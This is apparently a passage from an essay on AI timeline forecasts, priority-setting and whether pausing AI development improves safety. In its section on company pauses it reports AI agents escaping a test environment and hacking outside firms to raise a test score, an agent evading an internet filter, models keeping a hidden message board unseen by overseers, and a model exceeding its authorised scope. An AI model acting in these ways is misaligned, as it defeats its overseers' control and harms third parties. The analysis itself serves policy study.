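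*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is demanding. According to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

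AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey that has run since 2016. Katja Grace's group asks people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated when AI would be able to take over more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers used it. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when two kinds of AI will arrive: a "weakly general" AI that passes a set of tests, and a stronger system that must also do things like direct a robot to assemble a model car.

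| Who | Event | Even chance by | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| 59 safety leaders | AI can fill over 90% of roles | 2033 | February 2026 |
| AI Impacts | machines better at every task | 2042 | December 2024 |
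| Panel's superforecasters | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Panel's experts | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts | AI can automate every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and its members gave that a median chance of only 80%. Their answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and an even chance some years later.

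Most forecasts now expect transformative AI sooner than earlier ones did. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts' median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The wait researchers expected therefore fell from 45 years to 24 in seven years.

The heads of AI companies expect it sooner. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI could be two to three years away. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes to test for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity. The same month, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Benaich scores his predictions a year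 later, but he didn't define AGI, and Lee asks how anyone could score this one.

### Why the dates differ

Forecasts of transformative AI depend heavily on how it is defined. In the AI Impacts survey, the dates for AI that can do every task and AI that can do every occupation are 56 years apart, though a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains a similar gap in the 2023 results by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But the survey question was about when AI could automate every occupation, so deployment can't be the whole explanation. Respondents may think of different obstacles when they picture a surgeon or a plumber rather than a list of tasks. Neither date is very reliable as a precise estimate.

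Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, yet 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far easier to satisfy than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

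Forecasts also depend on who is asked and who replies. People who think AGI is a century away rarely choose careers in AI safety, so a gathering of safety leaders will lean towards early dates. The AI Impacts sample has the opposite problem. It probably includes too few employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents, and only 10% of the researchers invited replied.

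*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, where the study was done, and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Employees see new systems first, but they also work in the occupation AI has changed most and have reasons to believe in their employer's product. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

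The hardest disagreement to settle is whether AI will speed up its own development. If AI does the work of AI researchers, each improvement could make the next one come sooner. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in the late summer of 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies.

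In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Such rapid progress faces practical obstacles, because researchers work towards ambiguous goals and may need a long time to find out whether a new algorithm is better. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) defends the view that AI will spread like earlier technologies "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he doubts that any single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

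### What the measured trends support

The trend that most impresses people with short timelines comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for the best system of February 2026. It doubled roughly every four and a half months over that period, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

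If the faster pace continues, by mid-2027 AI will manage tasks that take a person a working month, and by late 2028 tasks that take a working year. At the slower pace, the dates are spring 2028 and mid-2030. However, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its tasks are mostly self-contained software work. An employee's month includes unclear instructions and colleagues who change their minds, so an AI that succeeds at month-long tasks of this kind might still not replace an employee.

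*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found a steadier trend, with broad, gradual progress and few sudden jumps. Experienced workers evaluated AI's work more than 60,000 times, across more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded around 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If this trend continues, by 2030 AI will complete most such text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time.

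Those figures could still leave people with plenty to do, even though they look close to full automation. If a project has ten tasks in a row and AI succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the project without an error only 35% of the time. If it succeeds at each task 97% of the time, that rises to 74%. Someone would have to check the work, unless the AI can catch its own mistakes.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks at METR's stricter standard of 80% success by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but it had scored 94% by September. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.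 Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

The AI Impacts respondents also did badly on mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI claimed that AI had solved one. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution. The 2054 date was odd anyway, because the respondents expected machines to be better than humans at every task by 2042.

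This record is a reason to shift the later forecasts earlier, especially the superforecasters' 2047. It is weaker evidence about the economy. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, though they had predicted just 4%. The record also covers only eighteen months, and many of the forecasts failed because progress kept to the faster pace it had shown since 2024, so their failures are not independent.

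### The test from interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might reveal what they expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue for looking at the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. They consider one outcome in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and another in which it drives humanity extinct.

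Both should make people save less. Someone who expects to be very rich in fifteen years has little reason to give up a holiday now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. When people save less and want to borrow more, lenders can charge more, so real rates rise. A simple version of the rule is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and *γ* is 1, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%, and a 10% annual chance of extinction would raise it to 13%.

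Chow and colleagues used inflation-protected bonds to test the link between real interest rates and growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. They found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They think share prices are a poorer guide, because the prospect of extinction lowers them while the prospect of rapid growth may raise or lower them. Enthusiasm for AI companies' shares therefore doesn't show how soon transformative AI may come.

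Real interest rates have risen, but the timing is a poor match for AI as the cause. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about −1% at the end of 2021 and around 2% through 2025. Most of the increase came in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. These bonds also yielded close to 2% in the mid-2000s, when few investors were thinking about transformative AI.

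That is good evidence that investors as a group did not expect an imminent transformation, but much weaker evidence about whether they gave one a modest chance. Suppose a bond pays out after *T* years, and there is a probability *P* that by then everyone will be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. That makes the bond worth a fraction *P* less to its buyer and raises its annual yield by −ln(1 − *P*)/*T*. A 10% chance raises the yield on a thirty-year bond by only about a third of a percentage point, and a 50% chance raises it by 2.3 points.

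A change of a third of a percentage point is hard to attribute to any one cause, because government borrowing and the cost of building data centres also push rates up, while ageing populations push them down. If *γ* is 1, the extra half a percentage point of growth that Cowen forecasts would raise the ten-year rate by about as much as a 5% chance of extinction within the decade.

Investors may also be wrong. Those who expect extinction can't easily profit from correcting the price, since they can only borrow and spend before the end, and banks limit how much they can borrow. Savings might even rise if workers who expect AI to take their jobs try to build up capital first. Economists have tended to expect human-level AI later than AI researchers do. In a survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected it before 2050 and the median economist after 2070. If bond traders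 share the economists' view, low interest rates mostly reflect an opinion that the forecasts already include, and forecasters who hold that view have recently underestimated the pace of progress.

### A priority for a spread of dates

People can set priorities without choosing one date for the arrival of transformative AI. They can estimate how likely it is to come early, and how much each project would achieve if it does and if it doesn't.

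Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years. Suppose a project to reduce existential risk is worth 10 if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late. A growth project, such as the slow reform of science funding, is worth nothing if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. The risk project is better when

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 4(1 − *p*)

which holds when *p* is above about 17%. Late arrival can be five times as likely as early arrival before the growth project catches up.

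If so little time is left that safety work can't do much, the early value of the risk project might fall from 10 to 3, which would raise the threshold to 40%. News that AI is closer than people thought therefore raises the probability of early arrival but also means there is less time to prepare.

The values are invented, but comparing the thresholds with the forecasts shows which disagreements matter. Among the 59 safety leaders, 73% put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% or more, a probability above both thresholds. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 28% by 2036, and the median date has since moved five years earlier. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, a straight line from zero today to 40% in 2050 gives about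 17% by 2036. None of these groups was forecasting transformative AI exactly, and AI that automated only research could arrive before AGI as the institute defines it.

If safety work can achieve a lot in the time available, even forecasters who are fairly sceptical of short timelines have reason to put it ahead of concerns about slowing progress, or at least to regard the choice as close. If it can achieve only a little, forecasters' disagreements about when transformative AI will arrive lead them to different priorities.

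The growth project may also keep some value after AI arrives. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The post adds a "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of them, with only a 50% chance that this gap lasts less than ten years. Interpolating between those dates gives about a 55% chance that such AI exists by the end of 2036, but only about a 20% chance that it is doing half the jobs by then.

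If the growth project is still useful during that gap, and so worth 2 rather than 0 when AI comes early, the first threshold rises only from 17% to 20%, but the second rises from 40% to 67%. Slow adoption therefore makes a large difference only to people who already doubt that safety work can achieve much.

### Dividing effort

Under the calculation so far, all resources go to whichever project ranks highest. This suits one person choosing a job better than a foundation whose budget is large enough to exhaust the best opportunities.

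Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a project adds the same benefit, in proportion to the project's expected value. The best plan is then to divide the budget in proportion to those expected values. The table uses the original figures for the growth project and shows the share that should go to reducing risk:

| Chance that AI comes early | Share for risk if its early value is 10 | Share if its early value is 3 |
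|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 35% |
| 10% | 44% | 37% |
| 20% | 53% | 41% |
| 40% | 68% | 50% |
| 60% | 81% | 62% |

If one foundation put the chance of early AI at 10% and another put it at 40%, they would disagree about how to spend roughly a quarter of the budget, even if safety work can achieve a lot. The thresholds remain but now mark the point where the budget shares are equal.

The same reasoning applies within safety work, where some projects produce results within months and others take a decade. A foundation might fund both tests of systems that companies are about to release and training for new researchers. The possibility that transformative AI arrives early deserves somewhat more weight than its probability alone would give it, because fewer people will have joined the field by then. However, money spent on training has more time to produce results if AI arrives late.

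Priorities within the AI safety field already vary with when people expect AGI. Among the safety leaders surveyed in February, those who expected it by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing AI from taking control against its developers' wishes than those who expected it later.

### Acting on a forecast that proves wrong

In the original example, choosing the growth project loses 10 if AI comes early, while choosing the risk project loses only 2 if AI comes late. If safety work is instead worth 3 when AI comes early, the losses are 3 and 2, and there is much less reason to err on the side of expecting AI soon.

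These figures leave out the risks of acting as though an early date were certain. A student who abandons a degree because they expect AGI in 2028 may be less useful in 2035. A donor who spends all of their $100 million by 2031 will have nothing left if transformative AI arrives in 2040, though one who spreads it evenly over twenty years will have spent only a quarter of it if transformative AI arrives in 2031. If a movement campaigns on "AGI 2027" and AGI doesn't arrive that year, people may ignore its next warning even if it is right.

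A missed date should change people's estimates, but often by less than critics will claim. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work will arrive by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2034. If 2027 passes without it, the chance of it arriving by 2034 falls to a third, but the chance of it arriving within the following ten years is still about 42%. Someone with those beliefs should have expected 2027 to pass without such AI, since they gave that a 75% chance.

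Forecasts can also be off by far more than a year or two. Kokotajlo is among the best-known advocates of short timelines, but in January 2026 his central 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Quoting only the median hides most of this uncertainty, and a plan that works only if the median is right will probably fail.

### Projects that are useful either way

Some work does not need a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive to justify it, such as installing germ-killing far-UVC lamps, securing computer networks against attack, and hiring civil servants who can understand a technical report. Nobody knows the arrival date, so these projects can be worth doing even though they may never be the best choice for someone who did.

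Suppose one of them is worth 5 if AI comes early and 3.5 if it comes late. The risk project is better in the early case and the growth project is better in the late one, but this project has the highest expected value of the three when *p* is between about 9% and 23%. That range includes the rough figure of 17% for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. If safety work is worth only 3 in the early case, this project beats it at every probability and beats the growth project whenever *p* is above 9%.

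This argument is easy to abuse, since nearly anyone can describe their favourite project as useful in every future. The project has to do well whether AI comes early or late, and a general education campaign that takes thirty years to show results does nothing if AI arrives in five. Someone who puts the chance of early AI at 50% and thinks safety work can still achieve a lot should also prefer the specialised risk project, which is then worth 6, compared with 4.25 for the flexible one.

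## Whether slowing AI produces more safety in practice

The earlier toy models assumed that someone could slow AI and that safety researchers would keep working during the slowdown. In practice, a slowdown makes AI safer only if companies or governments can achieve it, if neither rivals nor a later jump in capability cancel the delay, and if researchers use the extra time well. Before 2026, people argued about this mostly from analogies such as nuclear power and genetics. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped parts of their work, so there is now a little direct evidence.

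### From an open letter to proposals for law

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Willison (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

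In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for starting to slow AI development immediately, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

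He hoped that a slowdown would gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also promised to let evaluators in.

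Both companies made more detailed proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

OpenAI preferred an agreement between companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a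 company that broke it.

ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied the industry had no need to slow down together, and that he mentioned Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back without a general agreement, but it doesn't show what to do about a company that doesn't want to hold back.

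### What happened when companies stopped

The table lists the main pauses of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's first halt, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its August pause. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's second halt, and Reuters reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Safety work or reason given |
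|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | training to prepare its latest models for release | two weeks; its largest planned run of this kind waited until 28 August | stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | several weeks | work on alignment and security |
| OpenAI, September | other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | until it was confident of additional safeguards | an agent had got round internet restrictions |
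| OpenAI, late September | the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | shelved | the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November | the first stage of training for its next model | at least six weeks | better protection against theft, and better alignment |

These cases show that companies can and will stop, at least for a while, even when it sets them back against competitors. OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic had earlier held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

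It is harder to tell whether the pauses made anything safer. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, after its first halt. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. A few weeks of stronger controls had evidently not solved the problem of containing these systems.

OpenAI may still have become better at noticing trouble. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had shared an improvised message board for months during training, and that the company discovered it only after the Hugging Face attack. In September, OpenAI stopped a run affected by a second incident and disclosed that incident within days, though it may also have been easier to spot.

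According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has used its delay to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

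Those are measures of effort, mostly on security. Better security makes a model harder to steal but isn't evidence that the model has the right goals. Anthropic could also have moved the engineers without delaying anything. The delay matters because the next model will start training under the new protections instead of getting them halfway through.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market listing documents, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would be a legal risk, so the article, though sceptical, accepts that the company did postpone something. But Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its current sales.

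Evaluators embedded in AI companies could eventually check such claims. They have started work at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

Even with perfect reporting, five short pauses at two companies could provide little evidence about whether pausing improves safety. The companies chose when to stop, usually after something had gone wrong, and people tend to be more careful after an accident whether or not they pause. Nobody can observe what would have happened at the same company without the pause. Serious incidents are also too rare for counts over such short periods to be informative. If one happens every two months on average, there is a 61% chance of a month without any, even if nothing has improved.

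### What governments are willing to do

A company can restart whenever it likes, so a lasting slowdown probably needs a government. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes American rules on when AI above a given level of capability may be built. The group thinks the United States could require its companies to slow down today, with almost no preparation. One reader commented on the group's post that no existing law allows this, and that passing one would take longer than the short timelines under discussion.

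The American government has so far not wanted to slow AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The White House drew up a voluntary accord that supports steps similar to embedded evaluation, but the accord falls far short of limiting the speed of AI development.

China's reaction was hostile too. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep America's monopoly. This reading is easy to reach because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety. The American and Chinese governments have nevertheless agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. One expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the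 AI race could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

There is good evidence that AI can be slowed for weeks or at single companies, but only proposals for slowing it for years or across whole countries. The obstacle to a longer or wider slowdown is mostly political, and politics can change quickly after a disaster. In July, Altman, who had long favoured going faster, said the world might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

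### How much of the delay rivals leave

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. Those gaps limit what anyone can gain by slowing alone.

If a leading country slows its AI development while its rival continues at full speed, it can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead. For example, if the leader is nine months ahead and slows to half speed, its rival catches up after 18 months. By then the leader has made the progress that would have taken it nine months at full speed, so the slowdown has delayed the most advanced AI by nine months. If the leader slows to a quarter of its speed, the rival catches up after a year, and the delay is again nine months, as it would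 be if the leader stopped altogether.

This complicates Amodei's plan, because a year or two is longer than the lead he describes. He would widen the lead by restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers.

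Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that even a longer lead would not be long enough, because making the risk very small would take many years. He thinks the United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

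A leading developer can slow down for longer if its rival learns mainly by copying it, because the rival will then have less to copy and will slow down too. Mowshowitz considers the American lead larger than Amodei does, and he especially doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself. If he is right, a one-sided American slowdown could last longer than estimated above. But a mistake here could do serious harm, and a country that sees the leader stop may decide to invest more.

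The gaps between companies are narrower. Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026), so Anthropic's delay left its rivals free to move ahead. A pause by one company may make its next model safer, but it does little to postpone the day when somebody builds a dangerous one.

Amodei replies that good practices spread, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few candidates have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators on the day he announced it. But a company sacrifices far less by admitting evaluators than by postponing its next product, and there is little sign yet that long delays spread too.

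A joint pause would remove much of this problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes how all the leading developers would stop when one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development in that situation. The Hugging Face attack would have been a natural trigger. Amodei wrote that every company should act as if the attack had happened to them, but no agreement obliged them to do so.

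Companies that want to pause together must also be able to tell whether the others have stopped. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The same problem arises in Grace's arms-race game, described earlier, where each side has reason to hold back only if it trusts the other to do so.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports that the logarithm of this score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would also account for better training methods. But Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements such as better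 step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures as long as OpenAI measures its models with its own internal code.

### Computing power that piles up during a pause

A pause can also fail to delay dangerous AI even if everyone agrees to it. While companies are not training larger models, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, companies can use all of this at once. AI then reaches dangerous levels about when it would have anyway, but in one large jump instead of several smaller steps. That would be worse than no pause, because researchers would have missed the chance to study the intermediate systems.

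The size of the effect depends on what else stops. For illustration, let the computing power behind the largest models grow fourfold a year, and let better methods make each unit of it go three times as far. Together these make the best models' effective computing power grow twelvefold a year. The table shows what remains of a one-year pause in training larger models:

| What happens during the year | Possible jump when training resumes | Delay that remains |
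|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as before | 12 times | none |
| Methods improve half as much (1.5 times) | 6 times | about 3 months |
| Methods improve 1.5 times, and computing power doubles | 3 times | about 7 months |
| Neither improves | none | 12 months |

One reply to the argument is that a pause would reduce investment, so factories would make fewer chips. This reply has become less convincing now that companies earn large revenues from running their existing models. They would still buy chips to run them, and the same chips can usually train new models later.

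More than two dozen researchers have proposed separating the use of existing AI models from the training of new ones. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe a pause of perhaps ten years in training frontier models. Factories would make only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training new ones. People could keep using AI while the stock of chips able to train better systems stopped growing.

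AI methods could still improve during a pause. If they kept improving threefold a year for ten years, the gains would equal about four and a half years of ordinary progress, so a ten-year pause would delay progress by about five and a half years. Methods would probably improve more slowly without large experiments to test them. But they matter a great deal, since much of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient use of computing power, according to a member of METR's staff quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lifland would therefore cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which would also limit the search for better methods.

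Another reply is that governments don't have to permit the jump. If they let companies increase capability only in fixed steps, with a wait after each, the stockpile of chips does much less harm. Pachocki's successive limits and Amodei's waiting period both work roughly this way, though they depend on rules that stay in force after the pause.

Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training by six weeks, but because it continues smaller-scale research, this may delay dangerous capabilities by much less. Lifland's model gives a median delay of only two or three days, about 6% of the six weeks, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

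In the same model, a rule that looks milder has a larger effect. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this throughout the period when AI increasingly builds AI, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Unlike a single pause, a repeated wait slows the loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next.

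The 60–90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first of these milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Most of Amodei's extra year or two would still have to come from the agency lengthening the wait or from other limits.

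### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Amodei thinks the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with it. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

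That supports slowing down now, but the same reasoning can also be used to argue against it. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn what they needed to know in 2026, today's may be too weak for them to learn what they will need to know in 2029. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear as OpenAI's perplexity score falls further, and he says the company doesn't know what they will be. If today's models are too weak, delaying the next one would also delay the research that requires it.

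Some kinds of safety work depend on new models more than others. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what Amodei would use the extra time for: better-run operations, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. Companies can improve their operations and security without a new model, and interpretability researchers still have plenty to learn about existing ones. Only part of the testing and alignment work has to wait for new models.

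The message board at OpenAI existed for months before anyone at the company noticed it, which suggests there is also a large backlog of AI behavior that nobody has examined. If a thorough study of each generation takes nine months and a new one arrives every six, researchers will be more than a generation behind after two years. Spacing the generations nine months apart would let them keep up. If the gap grew to 18 months, researchers who depend on new systems would spend half their time waiting, so a steady slower pace is more useful for this kind of work than a long stop.

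Newer models can help with safety research. Delaying them postpones that help, but this doesn't cancel the benefit of having more time. Suppose the next model would double the speed of safety research, and dangerous AI would follow a year later. Researchers would do 24 months' worth of work at the present speed in that year. If both systems arrived six months later, researchers would first do another six months' work at the present speed, for a total of 30 months' worth. If the six-month delay came after the new model was available, the total would be 36. A delay therefore adds more safety research once researchers have the better model, provided that the company doesn't also use it to develop the dangerous system faster.

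Anthropic's 14-day rule is meant to give safety researchers a head start with each generation of models. During the wait, the new model may work on alignment and security but not on making its successors more capable. The weakness, as Tech Trenches points out, is that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety. Methods that make AI safer also often make it more useful, as earlier sections noted.

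How much safety research AI can take over is uncertain. Pachocki expects it to help with alignment and monitoring. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he thinks this help is unlikely to keep up with the full potential acceleration in pretraining, the first stage of training. He expects a rapid series of advances there "as soon as 2027". He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models become more aware that they are being tested. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". If Pachocki is right, leaving safety research to future AI without slowing anything else would let the gap between capability and safety widen.

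### Slowing early or slowing late

Bostrom advises hurrying until a powerful AI system exists and then pausing before deploying it fully. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

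A late pause gives researchers better material to study and better tools, but it holds back more progress per month. If AI comes to do most AI research and progress runs at four times its present speed, a one-month pause would hold back as much progress as a four-month pause today.

However, this last advantage disappears for a country or company with a fixed lead. A gap that would take a rival six months to close at today's pace would take about six weeks at four times the pace. The leader could therefore pause for six months now or about six weeks later before the rival caught up, and either pause would hold back the same amount of progress.

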